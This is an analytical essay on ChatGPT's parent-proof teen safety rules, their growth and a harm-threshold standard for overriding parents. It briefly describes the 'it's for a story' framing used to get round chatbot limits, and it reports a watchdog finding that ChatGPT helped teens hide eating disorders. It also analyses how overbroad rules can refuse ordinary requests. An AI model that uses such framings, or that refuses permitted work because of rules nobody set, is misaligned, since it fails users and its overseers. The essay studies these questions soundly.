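# Child-safety rules that parents cannot switch off in AI assistants, and whose values they carry

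## What a floor is, and the objection to it

Teenagers use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework, advice and company. Some of the companies that make these assistants apply extra safety rules to minors' accounts, and parents can switch off some of those rules. The rules that parents cannot switch off form the assistant's *floor*, and each of them is a *floor item*. Critics object that as a floor grows, the company that writes it gains more say over children's moral and religious upbringing, which they believe belongs to families.

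A floor item differs from a *default*, which is a setting that applies until someone entitled to change it does so. Image generation in ChatGPT is a default. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, it is on for teenagers unless a parent with a linked account turns it off. The switch the parent uses is a *parental setting*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) includes a rule that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings when talking with users under 18. No parental setting turns that rule off, so it is a floor item. Parents who think an affectionate artificial companion would help their lonely son cannot get one from ChatGPT.

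The settings screen does not always show which protections are defaults that a parent can change and which belong to the floor. For example, the "Reduce sensitive content" switch makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, unhealthy dieting and some other topics. It is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off, but a linked parent may be able to. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* warns that other teen protections may still apply after a parent turns it off. Some of the caution about each topic may therefore belong to the floor, and a parent would have to experiment to find out how much.

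Parental settings also depend on the teenager's cooperation, because either side can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified but loses control of the settings. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, which must cause trouble in some divorced families. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes the settings as "optional and flexible", but the floor is neither. It applies without a linked parent and stays in place after the accounts are unlinked.

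### How a company enforces a floor

Enforcement begins with a judgement about age, in which parents have no part. An account enters ChatGPT's teen version if its holder gives an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's software estimates that the holder is under 18. This estimate, called *age prediction*, relies on behaviour and account data, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* lists signals including the age of the account, the hours at which its holder is active, patterns of use over time and any stated age. The estimate can override a birth date that the user entered earlier. When in doubt, OpenAI treats the user as a minor, and an adult whom the software has misjudged must verify their age to leave the teen version. But a fifteen-year-old who lies about her age and behaves like an adult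 user gets no floor.

The company then attaches its rules for minors to the conversation, at a rank that users cannot override. The ranks come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Each instruction to the model has an *authority level*, which decides whose instruction wins in a conflict. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels, from strongest to weakest:

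| Level | Who can issue instructions at this level | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, by any message |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a message to the model | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model (the Spec also sets some defaults here) | OpenAI |
| User | Whoever is typing (again with some defaults from the Spec) | Developers and OpenAI |
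| Guideline | OpenAI, as a starting point | Anyone, even by implication |

For instance, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls root and system rules "hard rules", and the company counts the Under-18 Principles among them. These principles, announced in December 2025, are the part of the Spec that applies to users aged 13 to 17. They seem to belong at the system level, because OpenAI created that level for rules that vary with the product or the user, and gives age as its example.

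Parents have no level of authority of their own. When a parent uses a setting that OpenAI has built, OpenAI changes what the product offers or, presumably, its own system-level instructions to the model. The parent's choice then carries OpenAI's authority, but only on questions for which OpenAI has built a setting. If the same parent types into the teenager's chat that the family allows the topic, the message has only user-level authority, just as if the teenager had written it, and the Under-18 Principles override it. There is a decent reason for this, since a teenager could easily pretend to be a parent.

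A written rule has no effect until the model follows it, so OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, and it admits that training can lag behind an edit, can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and can never cover every situation that users come up with.

Partly for that reason, companies add classifiers, separate programs that check what users and the assistant write. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announces six teen policies that other developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable safety model that turns a written policy into a classifier. The model takes in a policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and returns a decision. Developers can run it during a conversation to filter answers, or afterwards on stored text.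 One of the six policies covers "harmful body ideals and behaviors".

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI also uses this approach internally, and that it allows rule changes in hours instead of weeks. This is relevant to the critics' worry about growth, because a company can extend this part of a floor by editing a text, without training a new model. OpenAI also says that its published policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal ones, so outsiders cannot read the whole text. Classifiers also make mistakes. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% at its release on OpenAI's own test of applying several policies, slightly higher than the company's much bigger GPT-5.

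Because the floor has so many parts, the one a family encounters can differ from the one on paper. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teen version. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that other advertised protections failed and some had become worse. Objections to the written floor and defences of it may therefore both miss what the assistant does.

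### Why have a floor, and whom it overrides

The case for a floor is that parental settings protect a child only if a parent uses them well. Many teenagers will have no linked parent. Others will have a parent who means well but is mistaken. Plenty of loving parents put a child on a diet, for example, but *Young people body image and food*, a South Australian government guide from Parenting SA, advises against encouraging young people to diet because dieting can restrict growth and lead to disordered eating. Some parents are themselves a danger to the child. If a company lets parents switch off crisis advice, violent parents can switch it off too, and the company has no reliable way to tell which parents are violent.

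Floor items override parents in two ways. A *restrictive item* stops the assistant from doing something even if the parents would allow it. In November 2026, OpenAI tightened the limits on what ChatGPT will tell teenagers about firearms, even when the question appears harmless (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). The published parental settings have no switch for firearms. A family that hunts may regard teaching a fifteen-year-old to handle a rifle as part of raising her properly, but it cannot get ChatGPT to relax the limits.

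A *guarantee item* makes the assistant do something even if the parents would forbid it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT urges teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. Some parents would prefer their child to come to them or a priest first, and would turn these referrals off if they could. OpenAI describes its hard rules in general as mostly prohibitive, which fits restrictive items. Guarantee items are less familiar and easy to overlook when counting the rules in a floor.

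Permissive parents object to restrictive items and strict parents object to guarantee items. The same household can object to both, wanting more freedom about guns and less about sex. A change that satisfies one group doesn't help the other, so loosening the firearms rule does nothing for a parent who doesn't want the assistant to give their child a crisis line.

Some strict parents' complaints are about missing settings rather than the floor. A parent can turn off Health, the ChatGPT feature that connects to medical data and fitness apps, but the teenager can still ask general health questions. This is because OpenAI offers no setting that blocks the subject, not because a safety rule requires ChatGPT to answer. Parents also cannot read their teenager's chats, which is a limit of the product rather than a rule about what the assistant says. Critics often treat these complaints as objections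 to the floor, but fixing them means adding a setting, whereas fixing a bad floor rule means deleting or rewording it.

### A fifteen-year-old's fast

A hypothetical case illustrates most of the difficulty. A fifteen-year-old Muslim girl asks ChatGPT to help her plan for Ramadan, the month when observant Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. Her parents also fast and are glad she wants to. The assistant must follow a rule against encouraging disordered eating in minors.

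The rule against encouraging disordered eating has good grounds. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Dieting in adolescence* reports that at least a third of Canadian girls aged 10 to 14 are dieting and using extreme methods of weight control at any given time. The rule doesn't mention religion, but applying it requires telling religious fasts from disorders, and the usual signs do this badly. Parenting SA treats skipped meals as a problem only when they happen often or have become a pattern, a test presumably meant for teenagers who hide their lunch. Under that test, the one-day fast of Yom Kippur is clearly not a problem. The daily fasts of Ramadan, however, are frequent and form a pattern over the month, unless the meals before dawn and after sunset count as moved rather than skipped.

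ChatGPT could simply plan the two meals. It could also add a paragraph on the warning signs of anorexia, which the parents might well take as a company's comment on their faith. Or it could decline and suggest that the girl talk to a trusted adult, which she has already done. If the parents dislike the answer, they can try changing the "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which covers unhealthy dieting. But OpenAI also names disordered eating as a risk area for teenagers generally, so ChatGPT may remain cautious even then. The parents could also receive an alert. OpenAI notifies linked parents when its trained reviewers identify behaviours that may go with disordered eating and could signal a health concern, and a reviewer might read the girl's plan that way.

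Suppose instead that she has been ill with anorexia, and Ramadan gives her a respectable reason not to eat in front of people. The rule that looked like an intrusion now works as intended. She might type the same words in both cases. OpenAI concedes that its models see only the current interaction and rarely know a user's full situation.

Or suppose the parents insist on the fast and the girl, who feels faint by noon, does not want it. If she tells ChatGPT this, the advice to find help offline is a guarantee item that works against her parents. The floor can therefore conflict with either a permissive family or a strict one over fasting, and the family may be right in one version and wrong in another.

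### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. Parents cannot remove the floor.
2. The developer chooses what goes into it.
3. Its contents reach past harms that nearly everyone recognises, into matters on which families' values differ.
4. Moral and religious upbringing belongs first to parents.
5. So the floor moves authority over upbringing from families to a company.

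The steps need quite different kinds of support, and people on both sides tend to argue for the one they find easiest.

It is almost true by definition that parents cannot remove the floor (1), but which rules make up the floor is a matter of fact. Someone has to set every parental switch to its most permissive position and see which rules remain. That takes tests as well as documents, because a rule that fails in practice does not override parents. The claim also holds only inside one product, since families can leave. OpenAI relies on the same reasoning when it gives developers wide latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. Families could put the same pressure on OpenAI, provided that the other assistants on offer do not have the same floor.

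Premise (2) concerns who chooses the contents, which can be checked against the drafting record and the law. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles, but a review gives it much less say than a vote would, so the premise looks sound for the Principles. The premise is weaker for any item that a law requires, because the company is then carrying out someone else's decision, though it may still choose the wording.

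Most of the dispute will be about whether the floor's contents reach into contested values (3). Settling that requires reading the floor item by item, testing what the assistant does with real requests, and giving some account of the *harm threshold*, the degree of expected harm to a child above which outsiders may override the parents. The fasting case shows why the reading has to be close. Hardly anyone defends encouraging anorexia in children, so the rule is controversial only in borderline cases, and a critic who objects only to those is complaining more about wording and enforcement than about the rule itself.

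OpenAI's own statements partly support the critics. The company said its models follow a chain of command, rather than their own view of what is good for society, because the alternative would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also said that the meaning of "helpful and safe" is a product of value-laden decisions. A chain of command leaves many such decisions to users and developers, but OpenAI itself decides the hard rules. It has committed to imposing rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes them necessary for the broad range of people who use the technology. Whether it has kept that commitment must again be checked item by item.

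The claim that upbringing belongs first to parents (4) is moral and legal, so it needs an argument about what parental authority is for and where it stops, rather than a test. If "first" means "only", the premise would rule out child-protection law, which very few critics want. The premise is much easier to accept if "first" means "unless there is a serious reason to intervene", but that reading also allows much of any sensible floor. A fifteen-year-old complicates the premise further, because she has religious convictions of her own, which may differ from her parents'.

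Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion (5) doesn't follow unless the assistant matters more than a single shop does. A bookseller who refuses to sell a teenager a certain book has not taken over her upbringing, and her parents can buy it elsewhere. OpenAI's comparison of AI to "basic internet infrastructure" suggests that it expects assistants to matter more than that, and a refusal by a utility has more effect than a refusal by a shop. Testing whether the floor moves authority would require evidence of how heavily teenagers rely on assistants for moral and religious questions, and how easily a family can switch to another assistant.

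Some of the authority may also go to the child rather than the company. When ChatGPT gives a frightened girl a crisis line's number against her parents' wishes, she decides whether to call, even though OpenAI wrote the rule.

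## What ChatGPT's floor for teenagers contains and how it grew

Whether ChatGPT's floor covers contested values depends on which rules it contains. An auditor can start by reading the documentation on which settings a linked parent can change.

### What a linked parent can change

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025 with six settings. By late November 2026, OpenAI listed eleven.

| Setting | Default in November 2026 | First listed |
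|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | September 2025 |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve OpenAI's models | On | September 2025 |
| Saved memories | On in most places | September 2025 |
| Voice Mode | On | September 2025 |
| Image generation | On | September 2025 |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | September 2025 |
| Study mode, which guides students instead of giving answers | Off | July 2026 |
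| Internet access for code that ChatGPT runs | On | By August 2026 |
| Cloud browser, with which ChatGPT visits websites | On | By August 2026 |
| Study hours, when new chats start in study mode | Off | August 2026 |
| Health | On where available | By November 2026 |

So parents gained control while the floor was growing. But only one of the eleven settings, "Reduce sensitive content", lets a parent widen the range of subjects and roleplay that ChatGPT will take on. The others govern features, data, study and hours of use. A parent can now change some settings by asking ChatGPT in ordinary language and pressing "Allow", but the request must match an existing setting. A father who wants ChatGPT to teach his daughter about rifles can't arrange it this way, because no setting covers it.

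Defaults deserve more attention than they usually get in this dispute, because many parents never open a settings page. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that lets the company train models on a teenager's conversations was off by default in August 2026. By late November it was on by default. A parent can switch it off in seconds, so it isn't part of the floor, but it may well affect more families than some rules that are.

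A teenager can also end parents' control by unlinking the accounts. Parents, who already cannot read the chats, then stop receiving safety notices, and Health becomes available again if they had turned it off. The floor stays in place until OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older, when all the teen protections end together.

### What stays on regardless

When a parent turns off "Reduce sensitive content", the other teen protections stay on. OpenAI says the change "does not make a teen account an adult account". Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to make the teen version safe even for families who don't use parental controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

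Most of what remains comes from the Under-18 Principles. When OpenAI announced them in December 2025, it named six areas in which the model should take extra care with teenagers:

- self-harm and suicide
- romantic or sexualised roleplay
- graphic or explicit content
- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

According to Fox News, the Principles require the model to avoid immersive romantic roleplay, first-person intimacy, and sexual or violent roleplay with teenagers, even when nothing graphic happens. The model should also put protection ahead of the user's autonomy when a safety risk appears, and it should not advise teenagers on hiding risky behaviour from their caregivers. CDO Magazine adds that these limits hold even if the user calls the request fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational. Without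 that provision, users could get round the limits by saying "it's for a story", which is one of the oldest ways to get round a chatbot's rules. But a girl who wants ChatGPT to read Romeo while she practises Juliet is also asking for romantic roleplay with an educational purpose. A sensible model would read the part, even though the rule taken literally forbids it.

Roleplay is also a problem for the auditor, because OpenAI limits it both in a setting that parents can turn off and in rules that they can't. In September 2025, the limits on sexual, romantic and violent roleplay belonged to the optional setting. In December, OpenAI put limits on the same kinds of roleplay into the Principles, which no parent can turn off, but it still lists roleplay among the things that the optional setting, "Reduce sensitive content", covers. If a mother turns the setting off so that her son can play a fantasy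 game in which ChatGPT describes battles, it is unclear from OpenAI's help pages whether she has lifted a limit on gore or changed nothing that matters to the game.

If the December rule does override the switch, parents could no longer make a decision by winter that they could make in the autumn of 2025. Critics would have most reason to object to this kind of growth, because moving a default into the floor takes away a choice OpenAI had offered parents, while a rule on a new subject does not.

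The referral to crisis services, the clearest guarantee, also comes from the Principles, but it builds on an earlier promise to all users. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, before the Principles existed, OpenAI promised that people using ChatGPT, including adults, would have easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information", and that customisation would not override this. A strict parent who wants to remove the crisis line is therefore asking OpenAI to give a child less than it gives everyone else.

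In August 2026, OpenAI added rules about how ChatGPT talks about itself and its relationship with the user. Alongside the rule on emotional dependence and feelings, they bar romantic language and any hint that ChatGPT is conscious. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the rules also bar terms of endearment. The November limits on firearms information complete the part of the floor that OpenAI has announced.

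Some other protections that stay on don't govern what the assistant may say. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a comparison of adult and teen accounts, shows that teenagers currently see no advertisements in any tier, a restriction few parents will want to lift. It also shows that safe search is on by default for teenagers in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

### What OpenAI added, and when

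The next table lists the main additions by date. A *product feature* here means a tool, reminder or notice, rather than a rule about how the assistant answers. Only floor items have an entry in the last column, because only they override parents.

| Date | Addition | Kind | Restrictive or guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Limits on graphic content, viral challenges, roleplay and extreme beauty ideals in linked accounts | Default | |
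| September 2025 | Switches for voice, memory, images and model training, plus quiet hours | Default | |
| September 2025 | Notices to linked parents about self-harm | Product feature | |
| December 2025 | Under-18 Principles: extra care in the first five risk areas listed above | Floor items (five) | Restrictive |
| December 2025 | Under-18 Principles: no help with hiding unsafe behaviour from caregivers | Floor item | Restrictive |
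| December 2025 | Under-18 Principles: advice to contact emergency or crisis services at imminent risk | Floor item | Guarantee |
| January 2026 | Content limits for every account that age prediction judges to be a minor's | Default | |
| July 2026 | Notices to linked parents when OpenAI closes an account over violence | Product feature | |
| July 2026 | More frequent break reminders | Product feature | |
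| July 2026 | Parental switch for study mode | Default | |
| August 2026 | No romantic language | Floor item | Restrictive |
| August 2026 | No encouragement of emotional dependence | Floor item | Restrictive |
| August 2026 | No implying that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness | Floor item | Restrictive |
| August 2026 | Homework reminders | Product feature | |
| August 2026 | Notices to linked parents about eating disorders | Product feature | |
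| August 2026 | Study hours | Default | |
| November 2026 | Tighter limits on firearms information | Floor item | Restrictive |
| November 2026 | Notices when ChatGPT ends a chat or suspends an account over violence (still rolling out) | Product feature | |

Only seven of the eighteen rows contain floor items, so counting every announcement as a new rule would greatly exaggerate the growth. Those seven rows contain eleven items, ten restrictions and one guarantee, which gives permissive parents more to object to than strict ones. The total depends on how finely the rules are divided. For example, the ban on romantic language extends the earlier limit on romantic roleplay, and firearms arguably fall under dangerous activities. Of the additions, emotional dependence and implied consciousness look most like new subjects.

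The notices to parents override the teenager, who may not want her mother to know, so they are not guarantee items. They give parents more information without taking any decision away from them. They go only to parents who have linked their accounts, and at launch OpenAI said that parents could opt out.

Two of the product features are harder to classify. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut, a homework reminder steers her towards study mode. None of the eleven settings turns it off, which could annoy a parent who is happy to let a tired child copy out one worksheet, but the reminder reflects a view about learning and has little to do with safety. Break reminders do have a safety purpose. Teenagers get one after 90 minutes' use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). They count as a feature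 here because the product sends them on a timer, whatever the conversation is about. An auditor who classed them as a guarantee would count two guarantee items instead of one.

These are the dates when OpenAI announced each rule, and some rules may be older. In December 2025, OpenAI said that the Principles had already guided its work on teen safety, including protections for users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. Some of what it published that month therefore described existing practice, which makes the floor seem to have grown faster than it did, but publishing it gave parents and critics something they could check.

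### Why the list grew

The most charitable explanation for the list's growth is that new harms came to light and OpenAI responded to them. A less charitable one is that people blame OpenAI for missing rules but rarely for excessive ones, while the meaning of "harm" widens, so the list would grow even if teenagers were in no more danger than before.

The December rules fit the charitable explanation well. In 2025 a watchdog group's researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. Ortutay reports that ChatGPT would tell them how to get drunk and high, explain how to conceal an eating disorder, and write a suicide letter to their parents. It usually gave a warning first, then a detailed, personal plan. The Principles cover substances, disordered eating, self-harm and concealment from caregivers, nearly the same problems the researchers had found. The researchers documented dangerous answers rather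 than injured children, but nobody should have to wait for injuries before banning instructions for hiding anorexia.

The August rules rest on a different kind of evidence. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship, and that half used AI companions regularly. That same year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people. But widespread use doesn't establish widespread harm, and justifying a ban on endearments as a remedy for overreliance requires a theory of what causes it. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had looked for the "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model. She was describing an attempt to anticipate harm. That doesn't show the rule is wrong,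 since OpenAI says it gives priority to prevention, but it does mean that the discovery of new harms only partly explains the rules.

The case for the blame explanation starts with which harms a company is likely to be blamed for. Suppose a proposed rule would prevent one serious injury a year among ten million teenagers, but would give one in a hundred of them a needlessly unhelpful answer. Without the rule, the injured child would be identifiable and her parents might sue, whereas the 100,000 teenagers who got unhelpful answers under it would just ask a friend. The rule may be well worth having, but a company that considered only its own interests would adopt it without needing to find out whether it was.

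OpenAI has faced a good deal of this kind of blame. The family of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT sued the company shortly before it introduced parental controls. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* quotes his mother, Maria Raine, who complained that ChatGPT knew her son was suicidal and had a plan, but "doesn't do anything". NBC Palm Springs reports other suits, including one filed in 2026 by families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI introduced its notices about violence the same year. The company disputes claims that its chatbot contributed to harm to children. It also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the parental controls.

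When OpenAI launched the self-harm notices, it admitted that some would be false alarms and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It is similarly cautious when it is unsure of a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new estimate can move an account into the teen version even after its holder has used the adult version. An adult placed in the teen version has to send a selfie or an identity document to a verification company. This is a real burden, but it is spread over many people, none of whom is likely to attract news coverage.

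This evidence makes the blame explanation plausible but doesn't establish it. Lawsuits usually follow harms. A death both reveals a danger and gives someone grounds to sue, so a rule that appears a month later fits either explanation equally well.

Blaming OpenAI for an omission doesn't always add to the floor, either. The table has four kinds of notice to parents and only one guarantee item, even though Raine's complaint that ChatGPT did nothing might have led to several more. OpenAI has mostly responded to the charge that it knew and kept quiet by notifying parents, which strengthens their position. When parents complain that ChatGPT said something terrible to their child, the pressure to add a restriction is more straightforward, because the easiest response is a rule against saying it.

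OpenAI also has reasons not to make its rules too long or too broad. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe space would go to a less safe model, and a floor that is too strict could also drive them there. When OpenAI extended its notices to violence in July 2026, it said they were not meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Parents also still have the "Reduce sensitive content" switch after fourteen months of additions to the floor.

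The idea that the meaning of "harm" widens over time comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who named it *concept creep* in 2016. He argued that psychology's words for harm, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, had come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. He didn't regard every such change as a mistake. People may start calling something bullying because they have finally noticed the harm it does.

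Judging by OpenAI's wording, its rules have expanded somewhat, both to new subjects and to milder cases. Notices to parents first covered self-harm, then violence, then disordered eating. The rules on romance first covered acting out a relationship and later covered terms of endearment. Notices about violence were at first triggered by the closure of an account, but within a few months the end of a single conversation was enough. On bodies and food, the September 2025 limits concerned "extreme beauty ideals", and the January 2026 version, as OpenAI described it, added unhealthy dieting and body shaming. The threshold for self-harm notices does not seem to have dropped in the same way. OpenAI alerted parents to signs of "acute distress" in September 2025 and to a "serious self-harm concern" in November 2026. This suggests that creep is not automatic, since self-harm attracts the most alarm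 and should have shown it first.

A blind rating of severity would be the most useful evidence for telling these explanations apart. OpenAI, or researchers it gave access to, could collect conversations that each new rule affected, remove the dates, and have clinicians judge how dangerous each conversation was. If the August cases were about as serious as the December ones but of a different kind, the company would have been discovering new harms. If severity fell steadily with each addition, that would suggest creep, or that the company was protecting itself from blame.

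If OpenAI bases its teen protections on evidence, it should sometimes remove one, because some will turn out not to help. None of its announcements between September 2025 and August 2026 describes withdrawing one. That fits the blame explanation, but a year is a short time to discover that a rule is useless, and the company might drop a rule without announcing it.

Internal records of how OpenAI drafted the rules would help too, and the lawsuits may make some of them public. A proposal that cites counts of bad conversations would suggest a different motive from one that cites an upcoming hearing. It would also help to compare OpenAI with developers who have seen the same research but whom families are less likely to sue. If those developers' floors grew just as fast, fear of liability would explain little.

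The December additions match the watchdog's findings so closely that, on present evidence, new harms explain them better than blame does. For the August language rules, I give more weight to anticipation and a widening idea of harm. The notices about violence could have either cause.

### How far the contents reach into contested values

Critics who fear that a company is settling moral and religious questions for families will look first for rules on religion, sexual orientation, gender identity and politics. None of these subjects is among the six risk areas that OpenAI named in December 2025, and none appears in the August additions or in press accounts of the Principles. The only explicit reference to politics is in the July notice about violence, which protects political discussion. OpenAI's statements about the floor give no reason to assume that it takes sides on these subjects, but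 summaries can leave things out, so an auditor should still search the latest full text of the Principles for them.

The floor restricts sexually explicit content and sexual roleplay, and these limits apply equally to gay and straight teenagers. They don't forbid factual answers about contraception. Families disagree about what a fifteen-year-old should learn on that subject, and the published rules leave most of that disagreement unsettled, so what a teenager is told depends largely on how the model answers.

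The floor involves a view of what a good adolescence looks like. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says the company aims to keep ChatGPT from becoming a substitute for real-world relationships. Most parents would probably agree with that aim, but some would not, or not in every case. The parents of an autistic boy might want him to rehearse a first date with ChatGPT playing the girl so that he can manage a real one, and the rule against first-person intimacy may well stop him. Putting safety ahead of autonomy is also a choice about upbringing. Some careful parents make the opposite choice, for example when they let their children climb tall trees.

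The rule about consciousness stops ChatGPT from suggesting to teenagers that it is conscious, although as OpenAI describes it, the rule doesn't require ChatGPT to say that it isn't. A family with firm views about minds or souls could object in principle. In practice, the rule mainly prevents a chatbot from telling a lonely child that it loves her, which a parent can want without having a theory of consciousness.

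Contested values are most likely to enter this floor through the rule against helping teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers. Parents of every outlook would probably welcome the rule when a teenager is hiding an eating disorder or a stash of pills, but its reach depends on what counts as "unsafe". A girl from a strict family might ask how to keep a boyfriend secret, and her parents may think he is exactly the sort of danger the rule is for. A boy might ask how to keep his father from finding out that he is gay, or that he has stopped believing in God, and he may be safer if his father never learns. If ChatGPT helps, it acts against the parents' wishes, but if it refuses, it may leave a frightened child without advice. The rule doesn't mention sexuality or religion, but applying it means deciding which of these secrets are unsafe, and parents have no setting that changes the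 decision.

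## Deciding whether a rule belongs in the floor

Anyone who writes a floor must decide which of a teenager's secrets are unsafe and which of her parents' choices an assistant should ignore, and that requires a standard for overruling parents. Doctors have argued about such a standard for decades, because some parents refuse treatment that their child badly needs. Under the *best interests* standard, outsiders may step in whenever parents choose anything less than the best available option for the child. Under a *harm threshold*, parents may make second-best choices as long as they don't put the child in serious danger.

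### Best interests and serious harm

American law and medical ethics usually appeal to a child's best interests. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued for a harm threshold instead and raised four objections to the usual standard. First, it is often hard to say what is best for a child whose life is not at stake, for example when parents refuse surgery for a cleft lip. Second, the answer depends on values. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their son may believe it would deprive him of salvation. Third, doctors tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones. Fourth, nobody really holds parents to the standard. Diekema admits that driving his children to Starbucks for his own morning coffee is not in their best interest, because they could be in a crash, but few people think he must stay at home.

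The last complaint matters most for a floor. It would probably be best for most fifteen-year-olds if their assistant shut down at 10 p.m., refused to write their essays and suggested a walk now and then. Under a best-interests standard, each of these could become a rule that no parent can remove, with no obvious place to stop. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman defends a looser reading, in which the standard only requires a wise choice among the alternatives. Diekema replies that a standard that tolerates second-best choices is in effect a threshold.

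His own threshold is a decision that significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options. Serious harm includes loss of life or health, loss of another major interest, and deprivation of basic needs. Diekema draws here on a list of goods, such as health, liberty and opportunity, that a rational person would want whatever kind of life she chose. He then sets eight conditions that the state must meet before it forces treatment on a child:

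1. **Serious harm.** The parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. **Imminence.** Someone must act now to prevent the harm. If there is time, doctors should keep talking to the parents.
3. **Necessity.** The child needs this treatment to avoid the harm.
4. **Proven efficacy.** Experts agree that the treatment works, which excludes experimental therapies.
5. **Net benefit.** The treatment does not itself put the child at serious risk, and it does clearly more good than the parents' choice, even after counting the damage to the family.
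6. **Least intrusion.** No option that the parents would find more acceptable would prevent the harm.
7. **Generality.** The state would step in for every similar case, whatever the parents' reasons, so a religious motive counts neither for nor against them.
8. **Publicity.** Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

A life-saving transfusion easily meets these conditions. The case of Colin Newmark, a boy with lymphoma, was harder. His Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40% chance of survival. Their refusal raised his risk of death from about 60% to near certainty, so it clearly met the first condition. But the Delaware Supreme Court left the decision to them because the treatment was itself dangerous and would probably fail. The court was judging net benefit, and Diekema accepts that others might have weighed it differently.

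Diekema would rarely force a vaccination, even though most paediatricians think that parents who refuse vaccines are making a mistake. In a well-vaccinated community, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to catch measles. A deep, dirty wound can justify a tetanus injection against the parents' wishes, but it does not permit doctors to add the chickenpox vaccine. Each rule in a floor should likewise be justified separately, because adopting one rule tends to lead to adopting related ones. A good case for banning sexual roleplay with minors, for example, is not enough to justify banning terms of endearment.

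Critics, including Birchley in *Harm is all you need?*, object that words like "serious" are too vague. Diekema concedes that applying the threshold takes interpretation, but answers that best interests is just as subjective and directs attention to the wrong question. Court decisions suggest that both the choice of standard and the definition of harm matter. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, a study of cases from several countries, found that courts overrode parents in 12 of 14 cases where the refused treatment was not meant to save the child's life. Both exceptions came from courts that used a harm threshold. In one, deaf parents in Germany refused a cochlear implant for their youngest child. The court weighed the harm of not hearing against the many hours the child would spend away from home learning to speak, and sided with the parents. A Dutch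 court might have ordered the implant, because the Dutch threshold considers only the child's health.

Whoever writes a floor should write down which harms count before arguing about particular rules. If only physical health counts, the floor won't cover sexual exploitation by a chatbot. If every setback to a teenager's wellbeing counts, the test becomes the teenager's best interests again.

### What changes when a company applies the threshold

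Diekema wrote his threshold for a state, which has courts. *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a defence of one position on vaccination ethics, argues that interference with a harmful parental choice is legitimate only if it involves a court, a child-protection agency or another government institution. OpenAI is none of these, and no judge hears from the hunting family before ChatGPT declines to discuss rifles with their daughter. But a company also uses much less force. A court can order a child's vaccination, while ChatGPT's refusal doesn't stop the family from teaching their daughter to shoot. The lack of a hearing is a reason to set a stricter threshold than Diekema's, but the lack of force is a reason to set a looser one. It seems sensible to keep the level of seriousness he requires and adapt the conditions that assume a single patient.

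Diekema's imminence condition needs the most adapting. A doctor knows how ill the child is, but whoever writes a floor rule is writing for millions of conversations that have not happened yet. Diekema included the condition because he thought doctors should work with parents while there is time. An assistant can't negotiate with parents, but the company can give them a switch or send them a notice, so the rule's writer can ask whether either would let parents prevent the harm.

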